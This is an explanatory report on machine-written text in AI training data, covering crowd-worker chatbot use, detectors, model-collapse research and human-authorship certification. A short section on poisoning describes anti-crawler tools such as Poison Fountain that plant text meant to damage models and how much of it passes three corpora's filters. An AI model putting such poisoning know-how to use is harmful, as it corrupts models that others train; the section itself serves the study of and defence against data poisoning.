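Paying people to write does not guarantee human-written text. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues as evidence that machine text had reached data from crowd workers. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. Using keystroke data and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, the share was around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. It fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use language models and made them harder to use, for example by disabling pasting.

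Text collected from survey panels can also be partly machine-written. Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people recruited through an online research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

The rates may be higher now. In June 2026 about half of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots, and 24% said they do so daily. Disabling pasting halved the rate, but some of the workers may have switched to retyping chatbot output.

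### Cleaning without certificates

Developers already clean their corpora heavily, but mostly for reasons other than removing machine-written text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the steps used to build FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, include blocking adult sites, removing near-duplicates within each crawl and applying filters like those for *Olmo 3*.

He and Govindan scored only pages that had already passed Dolma's quality filters, which were designed for cleaning training data, yet a quarter of the sites first archived in the first half of 2025 were still mostly machine-written. Some learned filters may even favor such text. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, keeps pages that score well with a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. The classifier behind another open corpus, DCLM, may favor chatbot explanations because, according to *Gaperon*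 (2025), it learned to prefer text resembling machine-generated instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

Removing duplicates helps only when someone posts the same text many times. Eighteen sites found by He and Govindan shared one advertising account and had over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow topic, such as eggs, and credited everything to a single invented author. A model can word every post differently, so removing near-copies would leave most of them in the corpus.

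If 33% of English pages are machine-written, removing everything the text detector Open Pangram flags would lower the share to about 12%. In other languages, it misses 64% of machine-written text, so a starting share of 17% would fall only to about 11%, even with no false alarms. The false alarm rate also varies between types of page, and on mixed-language pages the filter would discard more than a quarter of the human writing.

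Newer models make free detectors less useful. He and Govindan generated test sites with nine models from 2026, and the free detector Binoculars caught none of the sites from five of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In a separate test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages for about $100. At that price, checking the 38.7 billion documents left after the first filters for *Olmo 3* would cost nearly $3 billion. Open Pangram processed about 30 texts a second for Visokay and colleagues. At that speed, the same job would take about 360,000 machine-hours, which a large developer could afford. A developer could also train its own detector, or run Pangram's commercial detector on only a sample to decide which sources to drop.

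Old archives are the most reliable substitute for a certificate of human authorship. The 30 crawls from 2019 to 2021 hold roughly 48 billion captures with enough text to use, though many are repeat visits to the same page. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a pool of crawled text from before 2023 probably contains little AI writing, and later crawls probably contain more.

The date an archive captured a page is the one that counts, because the date printed on the page can be false and the age of the website is very weak evidence. Of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 68% had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

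### Judging a whole corpus

Someone who buys or inherits a collection of text may have no capture dates. *SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, proposes to score the collection as a whole, so that mistakes about single documents average out. It requires a sample of clean text from before chatbots but no examples of machine text. The method computes three statistics for each document:

- Vocabulary variety, such as the number of different words divided by the total number. Machine text tends to repeat itself more.
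- The frequency of rare phrases, which models tend to underuse.
- Disagreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is. They tend to agree more about machine text.

It then averages each statistic over the corpus, leaving out the most extreme documents. Let f be the three averages, μ their usual values in clean text, and Σ a matrix recording how much they normally vary and how they vary together. The contamination score is

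s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

If the statistics varied independently, the score would be an ordinary distance measured in standard deviations. A corpus that differed from clean text by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations on three statistics would score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When a corpus scores high, the curator examines it more closely and can remove the worst-scoring blocks of text.

The tests are very small. The main one used 36 corpora of 20 documents each, built from a handful of clean sentences and repetitive templates. The score's ranking of the corpora correlated at 0.93 with the true share of machine text. Vocabulary variety alone had a higher correlation, 0.97, probably because the templates were so repetitive. On text from four small language models, the AUROC for separating machine from human documents was between 0.81 and 0.97, with 12 documents of each kind.

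A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean samples flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones when the researchers set it using the same 15 documents that defined normal text. When they set it using 100 separate documents, the false-alarm rate fell to between 4% and 7% in every field. Anyone building a similar test should also set the threshold on separate documents, although most of the "legal" and "clinical" texts in this test were generated from templates.

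In the final experiment, removing suspect text did not improve the model, because the contamination had not harmed it. Before removal, the model recalled 100% or 88% of eight invented facts, depending on the kind of contamination, and recall dropped only when the filter began to discard the documents containing those facts. The researchers attribute this to the test's design, which let the model memorize the facts too easily. They also have not compared the score with ordinary detectors averaged over a corpus. Visokay and colleagues effectively did such averaging on millions of real pages, so for now developers have better reasons to trust that approach.

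Computing time is another obstacle. Running the three models on an ordinary processor took 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, and even a small training corpus has 200 billion. Graphics chips would be much faster, but the researchers had none.

### Contamination and poisoning

SynthSentry assumes that nobody is trying to fool it, which is reasonable for contamination because contamination is mostly unintentional. Poisoning means planting text to change the behavior of a model that later trains on it, so intent matters more than authorship. An ordinary recipe written by a chatbot is contamination but not poisoning. A person can also write a poisoned page by hand, and a certificate that a human composed it would be accurate.

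People sometimes use generated text to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measured how much text from tools that website owners use against AI crawlers would survive the cleaning steps of three public corpora. One tool, Poison Fountain, supplies text meant to damage models. The steps for C4, an older corpus, let through 50.8% of it, compared with 13.0% for FineWeb and 0.1% for DCLM. Between 2.0% and 6.7% of the text from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in pages of near-nonsense, survived.

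The choice of filter can greatly affect how much planted text gets through, even when the filter's designers did not have poisoning in mind. But a filter that stops one kind of planted text may favor another. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text a higher average score than FineWeb's ordinary pages, possibly because most of Poison Fountain's text reads like technical documentation.

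## Model collapse: when training on machine text does harm

Machine-written text may damage a language model that trains on it even when nobody planted it for that purpose. In 2023 several groups of researchers trained models on the output of earlier models, repeated the process, and saw the results get worse. They usually trained the later models only on that output, whereas real developers still have plenty of human text. Much of the debate since then has been about whether that difference matters, and to what extent.

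### Why rare things disappear first

A model learns from a limited sample of text, and its successor learns from a limited sample of its output. Suppose a dialect word turns up in one sentence out of 10,000, and each model exactly reproduces the frequencies it finds in 10,000 training sentences. The chance that the next 10,000 sentences don't contain the word at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

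If the word goes missing, neither the next model nor any later one is trained on it. If the word happens to appear in two sentences, the next model starts from twice the original frequency, but a later one can still lose it. The probability that the word has vanished after ten rounds is about 84% if it began in one of the 10,000 sentences and about 18% if it began in ten. A word that began in a hundred is almost certain to survive.

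*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes collapse mainly to statistical approximation error, which arises because each model learns from a limited sample of text. It also names two causes that would remain even with unlimited text. The model may be unable to represent the data accurately, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two humps, and the training procedure may introduce biases. Each new model learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own.

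### Nine generations of one small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on this output, which was as large as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

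The researchers scored each generation of the model on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, a measure of how unsure it is about the next token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before it was trained on Wikipedia text and 34 afterwards. When it was trained on generated text instead, its perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about who built medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

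In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. What developers do is much closer to the second version than to the first, since they still have the older web text when they train a new model.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably also made the decline steeper. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it would tend to drop more unusual phrasing at every step than ordinary sampling does. But every generation started from the model that had done best on real Wikipedia text, and Shumailov and colleagues say this may have made the damage look smaller.

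### Replacing the old text or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation of models only on its predecessor's output with training it on all the data so far, including the original real data.

They worked out the consequences for linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on several inputs. Let E₁ be the error of the first model, which trains only on real data. With T data points per generation, d inputs and noise of variance σ²,

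E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

Earlier work had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the error after n generations is n × E₁. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the batches accumulate, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. The squares appear because the nth batch makes up 1/n of the accumulated data. Its random noise therefore shifts the estimate by 1/n as much as it would alone, and the error measure squares that shift. After ten generations, the error has grown by a factor of 10 under replacement and 1.55 under accumulation.

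A third arrangement tests whether accumulation helps only because it provides more data. The nth generation trains on n times as much data as the first, all of it from the previous model.

| Generation | Replaced by an equal batch | Replaced by a batch n times as large | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
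| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The extra data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. To stop it without keeping any real data, the batches have to grow faster than linearly in n, as Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens such results for simple models. It proves that collapse occurs with probability one, not just on average, unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

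Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on short children's stories. With replacement, each generation predicted held-out stories less well than the one before, while with accumulation the predictions stayed as good or improved. Replacement did more damage when the models sampled their text more conservatively, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

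GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment measured how well later models preserved simple chatbot fiction. This is a reasonable test of the mechanism, but the stories probably contained far fewer rare words and facts than the web does. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the loss but did not prevent it. The later models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories.

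Accumulation limits the damage from machine-written data, but a factor of 1.55 is still an increase. In this model, a developer who ignored all the generated data and kept refitting the original data would stay at E₁, so a developer who could recognize the generated data would do better to leave it out.

### A ceiling on what more data can do

The regression model above treats errors in generated data as random noise, which partly averages out. But a chatbot may overuse certain phrases or give the same wrong answer every time someone asks. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes data from a source whose errors consistently go in the same direction.

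Let p be the machine-written share of n training examples and d the number of quantities to estimate. Let c² be the average squared gap between the machine's answers and the true ones, leaving noise aside. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the data grow, but the second doesn't depend on n, so the error can't fall below it however much data of the same mixture is added. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. The share is squared because a model fitted to the mixture ends up a fraction p of the way from the truth to the machine's answers, which makes its squared error p² times the squared gap between them.

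According to the paper's abstract, a 1% share of synthetic data can be enough to cause model collapse. That is true if the dataset keeps growing, but the added error depends on the square of the share, so small shares add very little. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error from a 1% share matches the ordinary error only when there are 10,000 examples for every quantity to estimate. At a 33% share, about nine examples are enough. These figures can't be carried over to language models, but they suggest that the difference between 1% and 33% contamination matters a great deal.

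The language experiment in the same paper showed a milder effect than the theory describes. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on mixtures of chatbot-written children's stories and imitations of them by a smaller model. With moderate amounts of imitation, the model still improved with more text, but more slowly. The researchers expect the gains to eventually stop or become very small, but don't report reaching that point.

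Dohmatob and colleagues also examined two remedies. The first gives machine-written examples less weight, but as the data grow, the best weight falls to zero, so the developer ends up using only real data. The second mixes fresh real data with each new model's output over several rounds. This restores the normal gains from more data, but in their tests it did worse than using the real half alone. Both remedies require knowing which examples are real, so the researchers stress preserving and labelling real data.

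### Eight meanings of collapse

Accumulating machine text alongside real data keeps a model's error bounded but higher than it would be with real data alone, so whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions in use. Three concern average error, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose all variety, merge or drop whole categories, lose rare cases, or include things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

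Two research groups drew opposite conclusions from the same result. One retrained an image generator on its own pictures of faces, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. That group called the result collapse. The other took the same graph as evidence that accumulating training data across rounds avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming forecasts depend on conditions that don't match practice. Developers keep their old data, train on more data each time, filter it better, and add machine text to human text instead of replacing human text with it. Given these practices, they expect no catastrophic rise in average error. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much or how fast. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so their forecast isn't independent support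 for that study.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about speed is less convincing because it concerns only the time until a single outcome remains, which they acknowledge is the most extreme result. In the simple copying process described above, the expected number of generations this takes is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. They conclude that with a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But a fact that appears on a single web page has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round of copying, however large the web is.

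Keeping old data protects that page from deletion, but its share of the collection still shrinks. If nine later batches of equal size never mention the fact, it falls from one sentence in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and a developer who trains on a random tenth of the collection will miss it 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues describe such sampling as perhaps more realistic than using everything. Average error seems to level off in that case, but they know of no proof, nor of any work connecting the loss of rare material to whether data accumulate. The limit of 1.64 therefore applies only to average error.

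*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single chain of models ends up far from the truth, rather than by an average over many chains. A developer trains only one such chain, and it can go wrong even when the average is good.

### A thousand models and one round of machine text

Researchers at Meta and elsewhere ran the largest direct test. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The human side of the mixture was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the machine text in two forms:

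- Rephrased text: the model rewrote web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers.
- Textbook-style text: the model wrote new chapters and tutorials from outlines or keywords drawn from the web.

They judged the trained models by their loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on text from 14 varied English sources and a Wikipedia collection.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
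|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | About the same as the amount of data grew, but worse for larger models |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger amounts of data |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

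In finer tests, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any machine text does harm, though Kang and colleagues still see the pattern of model collapse in the textbook results.

The difference between the two kinds of text may come from who supplied the content. Rephrasing keeps a person's content and changes the wording. A textbook chapter written from an outline contains mainly what the generating model had already learned, so it can add little to the corpus and may repeat that model's mistakes. A larger generator did not always help. An 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse at encyclopedic rewriting.

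Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text for the comparison, and they liken the encyclopedic rewriting to aggressive filtering. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing junk, which an ordinary filter could also do. They also tested only one generation and measured mostly average loss, so they could have missed some decline in rare material. The machine text used a slightly narrower range of words than the web.

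Ordinary contamination also differs from text that researchers deliberately rephrased. Kang and colleagues knew the source of every document and could set the share of rephrased text at 30%. Someone collecting web pages gets rewritten product descriptions, invented egg experts and edited human essays in unknown proportions.

### Checking the text instead of tracing it

A developer that can judge a text's quality might not need to know who wrote it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a loop in which a model generates data, a person or a better model accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on the accepted items.

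In their regression model, the checker has a rough belief about the true answer and accepts any data point close enough to it. Filtering can improve the next model because the checker adds information that the first model lacked. In the long run, though, the models converge on whatever the checker believes. Suppose the true value is 100, the model's estimate is 110, and the checker believes it is 102. Repeated filtering pulls the estimate toward 102, much closer to the true value. But a model that started at 101 would also move toward 102 and end up worse. The checker's strictness affects how fast the models converge, but not the value they converge on.

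Yi and colleagues tried this with a model that generates handwritten digits, starting from only 500 real images. After 40 rounds with a checker, the model produced clear digits comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, but without a checker it degraded badly. They also found the predicted pattern when they trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarize news.

Checking works best where someone can recognize a correct answer without having written it, as with a computer program that can be tested. It is much harder with a short story or a regional idiom. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if people keep selecting the outputs they prefer, models converge on the kind people like most and lose variety. A checker could therefore keep the text accurate while worsening the loss of rare material.

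### How much human text is enough

Estimates of how much human text prevents collapse depend on what counts as harm. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds, in a simple statistical model of language, that training only on machine text always causes collapse, and that mixing in human text prevents it if developers carefully limit the machine text. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, 10% human text prevented most of the damage. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a proof that error stays bounded if the human share never falls to zero, and note that accumulating data can keep error bounded even if that share falls toward zero.

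Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, examined what happens when a developer can't tell the two kinds of data apart. In their simplest case the developer is estimating an average. The first batch is entirely real. In each later batch a share α comes from the latest model and the rest is real, and the developer gives every example equal weight. If the first batch gives an error of V₁ = 1, the error after t batches follows

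Vₜ = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² × Vₜ₋₁ + 1/t²

The table applies this formula to ten batches. For comparison, the last column gives the error if someone could identify and remove every machine-written example, assuming all examples are equally noisy.

| Machine share of new batches | Error with everything mixed | Error with machine data removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
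| 75% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1.55 | 1.00 |

When 25% of the data is machine-generated, knowing the source of each batch reduces the error by about a quarter. At 75%, it more than halves the error. Without knowing the source, the error still falls at the normal rate as long as the machine-generated share is no more than half, so four times as many batches cut it to about a quarter. At 75%, four times as many batches only halve it.

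The halfway mark also appears when sorting examples into two classes. Suppose the previous model puts some kind of example in the wrong class. If more than half of the new examples of that kind carry the model's label, most of their labels are wrong, and a learner that minimizes its mistakes on the data can keep the error indefinitely. Amin, Bie and colleagues prove that other learning methods can still reach the right answer at any level of contamination, but the proof does not account for how much computation those methods need.

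Language models are far more complicated than an average or a two-way classifier, so one half is not a safety limit for the share of machine text in a corpus. It is still a reason to care about which part of the web a developer uses. Models write about half of new articles, so a corpus of only new articles would be close to majority machine text.

The source of the machine text matters as well as its share. Wu and colleagues treat developers as a network in which each model may learn from several others and from human data. Suppose company A keeps using human text and company B trains only on its own output. A new model that learns from A alone stays accurate, because A's output is still grounded in human text. If it learns from both A and B, its error eventually grows along with B's, despite the good data from A. In this theory, one source that no longer trains on human data is enough to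 make the error grow. Real web text is a mixture from many models, and most of their developers still train on human text, so the theory is more worrying for narrow sources than for the web as a whole.

### When the source of a text matters

A developer who adds a minority of varied web text to a large archive of old human text probably faces little risk of average-case collapse. Knowing the source of each page would improve the result somewhat, but quality filters might provide much of the same gain.

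The protections that the theory relies on may be missing for someone who wants Kazakh writing about events in 2026. No archive from before 2022 contains it. There may be so little of it that a few prolific websites could supply the majority, perhaps all using the same chatbot with the same mistakes. Detectors for Kazakh are poor, and a checker who knows the language well may be hard to hire. Reliable information about where the text came from would therefore be more valuable. Much the same can be true of rare facts, minority dialects and unusual opinions in English.

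The useful thing to know about a text is where its content originated. A chatbot essay that someone retypes by hand does the same harm to a corpus as a pasted one. A human article that a model has reworded may do no harm, at least in the first generation.

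## What certified text would add to a training corpus

A data company could buy writing, run every submission through a copy-typing test and certify whatever passes. A developer would gain from this only if the certified text had a larger share of genuine writing than the submissions as a whole. The most realistic rates for estimating this come from the Duolingo exam, where the best model built by Niu and colleagues caught 41% of copied answers and flagged 1% of honest ones.

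### What the test does to 10,000 submissions

If 3,000 of 10,000 submissions are copied, the test misses 1,758 of them and wrongly rejects 70 of the 7,000 genuine ones. The company certifies 8,688 submissions, and about 80% of those are genuine, compared with 70% before testing. The table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of copying.

| Copied, out of 10,000 | Pieces that pass | Genuine share before | Genuine share after |
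|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8,688 | 70% | 80% |
| 1,600 | 9,253 | 84% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9,496 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 9,860 | 99% | 99.4% |

A test with false-alarm rate a and miss rate m multiplies the ratio of genuine to copied pieces by (1 − a)/m, whatever the starting mix. Here that is 0.99/0.586, or about 1.7. A test that missed only 5% of copies would multiply the ratio by about 20.

All four mixes are assumptions. The 30% row is close to the share of plagiarized essays among the KLiCKe submissions. The survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero suggests a lower share. A third of respondents had used a language model, but most of them did so only sometimes, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, so the machine-assisted share of answers was probably well under a third.

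Suppliers also differ in how much machine-written text they deliver. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% looked machine-written. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth company, about 16% did. Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, funded the study and built the detector. A buyer who dropped the thirteenth company would be left with a rate under 1%, whereas Duolingo's test would only cut 16% to 10%.

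The exam rates may not carry over to other writing, such as long essays or reworded chatbot text.

Even the modest gain in the top row could matter where certified text makes up most of a dataset. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, the error that extra data cannot remove depends on the square of the machine-written share. If all the copied pieces came from chatbots, cutting their share from 30% to 20% would more than halve that error.

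### Compared with detectors and old archives

An ordinary text detector would help the same company much more. If Pangram did as well here as in the study by Desai and colleagues, only 90 of the 3,000 copied essays would get through, and 98.7% of the accepted essays would be genuine. Adding the keystroke test afterwards would raise that to 99.2% if the two made independent mistakes, but would also reject 70 genuine essays.

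Nobody knows whether their mistakes are independent. Duolingo's 41% catch rate was measured on copies that a text detector had already helped to find. A developer who runs a detector would want the catch rate on the copies the detector misses.

Old archives need no test of human authorship because they predate chatbots. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes one such archive, prepared from books that Google scanned at Harvard's library, with 983,004 public-domain volumes containing 242 billion tokens. However, about 60% of the wider collection dates from 1820 to 1920, and scanning errors remain in the text. A model can learn a great deal of English from these books, but nothing about the world in 2026.

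A developer may not want only human text. Of the training sets that Kang and colleagues compared, plain web text matched the word frequencies of the test texts most closely, but training on it gave worse results than training on a mixture of web text and machine rewrites.

### Seven thousand books and 20 trillion tokens

Labels certifying human authorship cover far too little text to change the make-up of a large corpus. The latest published figures for the American and British schemes total about 7,000 books. If those books matched the Harvard volumes' average of about 231,000 tokens, they would hold about 1.6 billion tokens. The true figure is probably lower, since an 80,000-word novel is only about 107,000 tokens at the usual rate of four tokens to three English words.

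DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in *UberWeb* (2026). All the labelled books together would make up about one in 12,000 of those tokens. If a tenth of the corpus were machine-written, adding the books would lower the machine-written share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

The label schemes would need some 866,000 books of the Harvard length to make up 1% of such a corpus. The Authors Guild took about 14 months to reach 5,000 titles, and at that pace 866,000 would take two centuries. If writers were hired instead and worked as fast as the people who wrote the KLiCKe essays, about 730 words an hour, producing 200 billion tokens would keep 100,000 of them busy full time for a year.

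### Who would certify, and who would not

Certified text would come only from people who had a reason to certify it, such as authors whose books compete with chatbot-written ones. In Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026), Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, argues that AI-generated spam titles are putting pressure on authors to set their work apart. Dillon reports that most of the members the Society of Authors met at the Romantic Novelists' Association conference had already registered their books. Those members had come to talk to the Society, so this is weak evidence about romance writers in general, but a corpus of labelled books could easily contain a lot of romance.

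People have little reason to certify a forum reply, a repair guide or a complaint about a landlord, and much of the variety in web text comes from writing like this. Lawyers and doctors could rarely share their keystroke logs, because the logs would include what they typed and deleted about clients or patients.

The tests rule out some kinds of writing. Prolific offers its customers a check on how participants behave while answering, but advises against using it when a task asks people to research something, summarize outside sources, or give very short answers. Its example is a 150-word summary, based on Wikipedia, of how coffee production spread. An honest participant has to leave the page to read, which looks like cheating. The check therefore suits opinions and personal experience better than the explanatory prose that developers value.

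Labels also favour English. The three national schemes with published totals or rules are American, British and Canadian. A developer who insisted on human-written text would lose most of what exists for some smaller languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes 4.8 trillion tokens that machines translated from a shared sample of 155 million English documents into 36 languages, an average of more than 130 billion tokens per language. It is the largest open corpus for many European languages with little text online. A developer with such a rule would exclude it because machines chose all the words, even though people presumably supplied most of the content and it resembles the rewritten web pages that helped Kang and colleagues' models.

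The effect of false alarms looks small by comparison. Eastern Asia had the highest false-alarm rate in Niu and colleagues' test, but if a developer dropped the flagged answers, the region's share of the honest answers would fall only from 13.0% to 12.8%. A stricter filter might skew the text more, and regional false-alarm rates at other thresholds are unknown.

### What payment does to the evidence

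Developers already pay for human writing, mostly without asking how people wrote it. *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off* (Vatner, 2025) reports that HarperCollins made a deal with Microsoft worth $5,000 a book, half of it for the author. Publishers Weekly reports that the book distributor Ingram has warned publishers that AI companies are increasingly buying printed books and scanning them for training. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement comes to about $3,100 a title, according to *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), which implies that it covers several hundred thousand titles. Very few of those could have carried a label certifying human authorship, because the Authors Guild's label did not exist until 2025.

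No model developer appears to have described a corpus selected using human-authored labels, keystroke logs or personhood credentials. The nearest thing is a licensing company, Created by Humans, whose chief executive, Trip Adler, promises AI companies that "all content was created by humans", according to Publishers Weekly's *Created by Humans Launches AI Rights Platform for Authors* (2025). The company's evidence is an identity check and a box that the author ticks to confirm that no AI helped write the text.

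A ticked box declaring a text human-written is weaker evidence when money depends on it. Rasenberger defends the Guild's $10 fee and multi-step application by saying scammers don't "put a lot of effort into things". That may be true when the reward is a logo that sells a few extra copies. But at $2,500 a title, someone who got ten chatbot novels into a licensing deal would collect $25,000, enough to justify the fee and the paperwork.

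How a platform pays can reduce this temptation. Trip Adler expected payments to follow sales figures, so a chatbot-written novel that nobody had bought would earn almost nothing. Sales are also hard to fake cheaply. But paying by sales rewards books that are already well represented and gives little to a regional memoir that sold 90 copies, which is closer to the rare material a developer risks losing.

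Discovering later that an author lied doesn't help much, because the Guild can withdraw the label but can't remove the book from a model already trained on it. If the contract held back part of the fee for a few years, the author would at least risk losing that money.

Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, summarizes the paper's point that licence fees go to rightsholders, who are often publishers rather than writers. Writers who don't receive the fees have little reason to keep drafts or run a keystroke recorder for a buyer, and the publisher who signs the contract may know less than the writer about how the book was written.

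Many of the writers with the best evidence that their work is human-written would rather not sell it for AI training. Natalie Standiford, a novelist quoted in the Authors Guild's announcement of its wider scheme, likes the label because it signals that her work "wasn't stolen from other authors' work", as she thinks AI works essentially are. In the report on its own scheme, the Society of Authors asks authors to sign a petition for a law requiring AI firms to disclose their training data. TechRadar's *'Unlicensed, unrestricted AI training could destroy the ecosystem for books'* (August 2026) features that warning from the Guild as its quote of the day. By September, authors had brought at least 15 lawsuits against AI companies, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026).

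The objection is often to training without permission. The Authors Guild is a partner of Created by Humans and receives 1% of the fees from authors it brings in, according to its *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform*. Authors on the platform choose which books to offer and can decline each deal within seven days. Nobody seems to have asked label holders whether they would license their books. Quite possibly, a searchable public database of human-written titles mainly helps developers find books whose authors don't want them used for training.

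The licensing market may also be moving away from training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them. If buyers mainly want articles that a chatbot can look up and summarize, accuracy will matter more to them than proof that a person typed the text.

### A supplier that does watch people write

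Prolific comes closest to selling writing with evidence of how it was written. *Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) describes a test that looks for 15 behaviours, such as pasting and switching tabs, while participants answer free-text questions. The test works in survey programs and in AI TaskBuilder, Prolific's tool for collecting data for AI projects. It may miss someone who reads a chatbot's answer off a phone and types it in, because that person neither pastes nor switches tabs.

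Prolific reports that 98.7% of the answers it flags as AI-written are AI-written, and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of honest answers. If both figures come from the same test, at least 31% of the test answers were AI-written, because otherwise false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags. Where only 1% of answers are AI-written, at most 63% of the flags would be correct. Haycraft Mee does not give the share of AI-written answers that were flagged, which is the figure a corpus builder needs most. If half of the test answers were AI-written, that share would be about 46%, close to Duolingo's.

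Prolific also offers customers double their money back for any AI agent that gets through. This gives the company a reason to care about quality, which a label alone does not. But the guarantee doesn't cover people who copy from a chatbot, and Prolific uses its own check to decide whether a participant is an AI agent.

### Where a small amount is enough

Certified text is much more useful for measurement than as bulk training data. To measure a detector's false-alarm rate, researchers need text that they know people wrote. They cannot use the detector to choose it, because that would remove the human texts that the detector gets wrong. Evidence about how someone wrote a text lets researchers choose samples without the detector.

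The reference set has to be very clean, however. If a share c of it is machine-written, a detector that never flags human writing and catches 97% of machine writing will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.97c. The apparent rate is about 1% with 1% contamination, and nearly a fifth with the 20% left over in the first row of the table. A remote keystroke test alone can't produce a set this clean, so people would have to write it under supervision, on machines with no internet connection and with their phones elsewhere.

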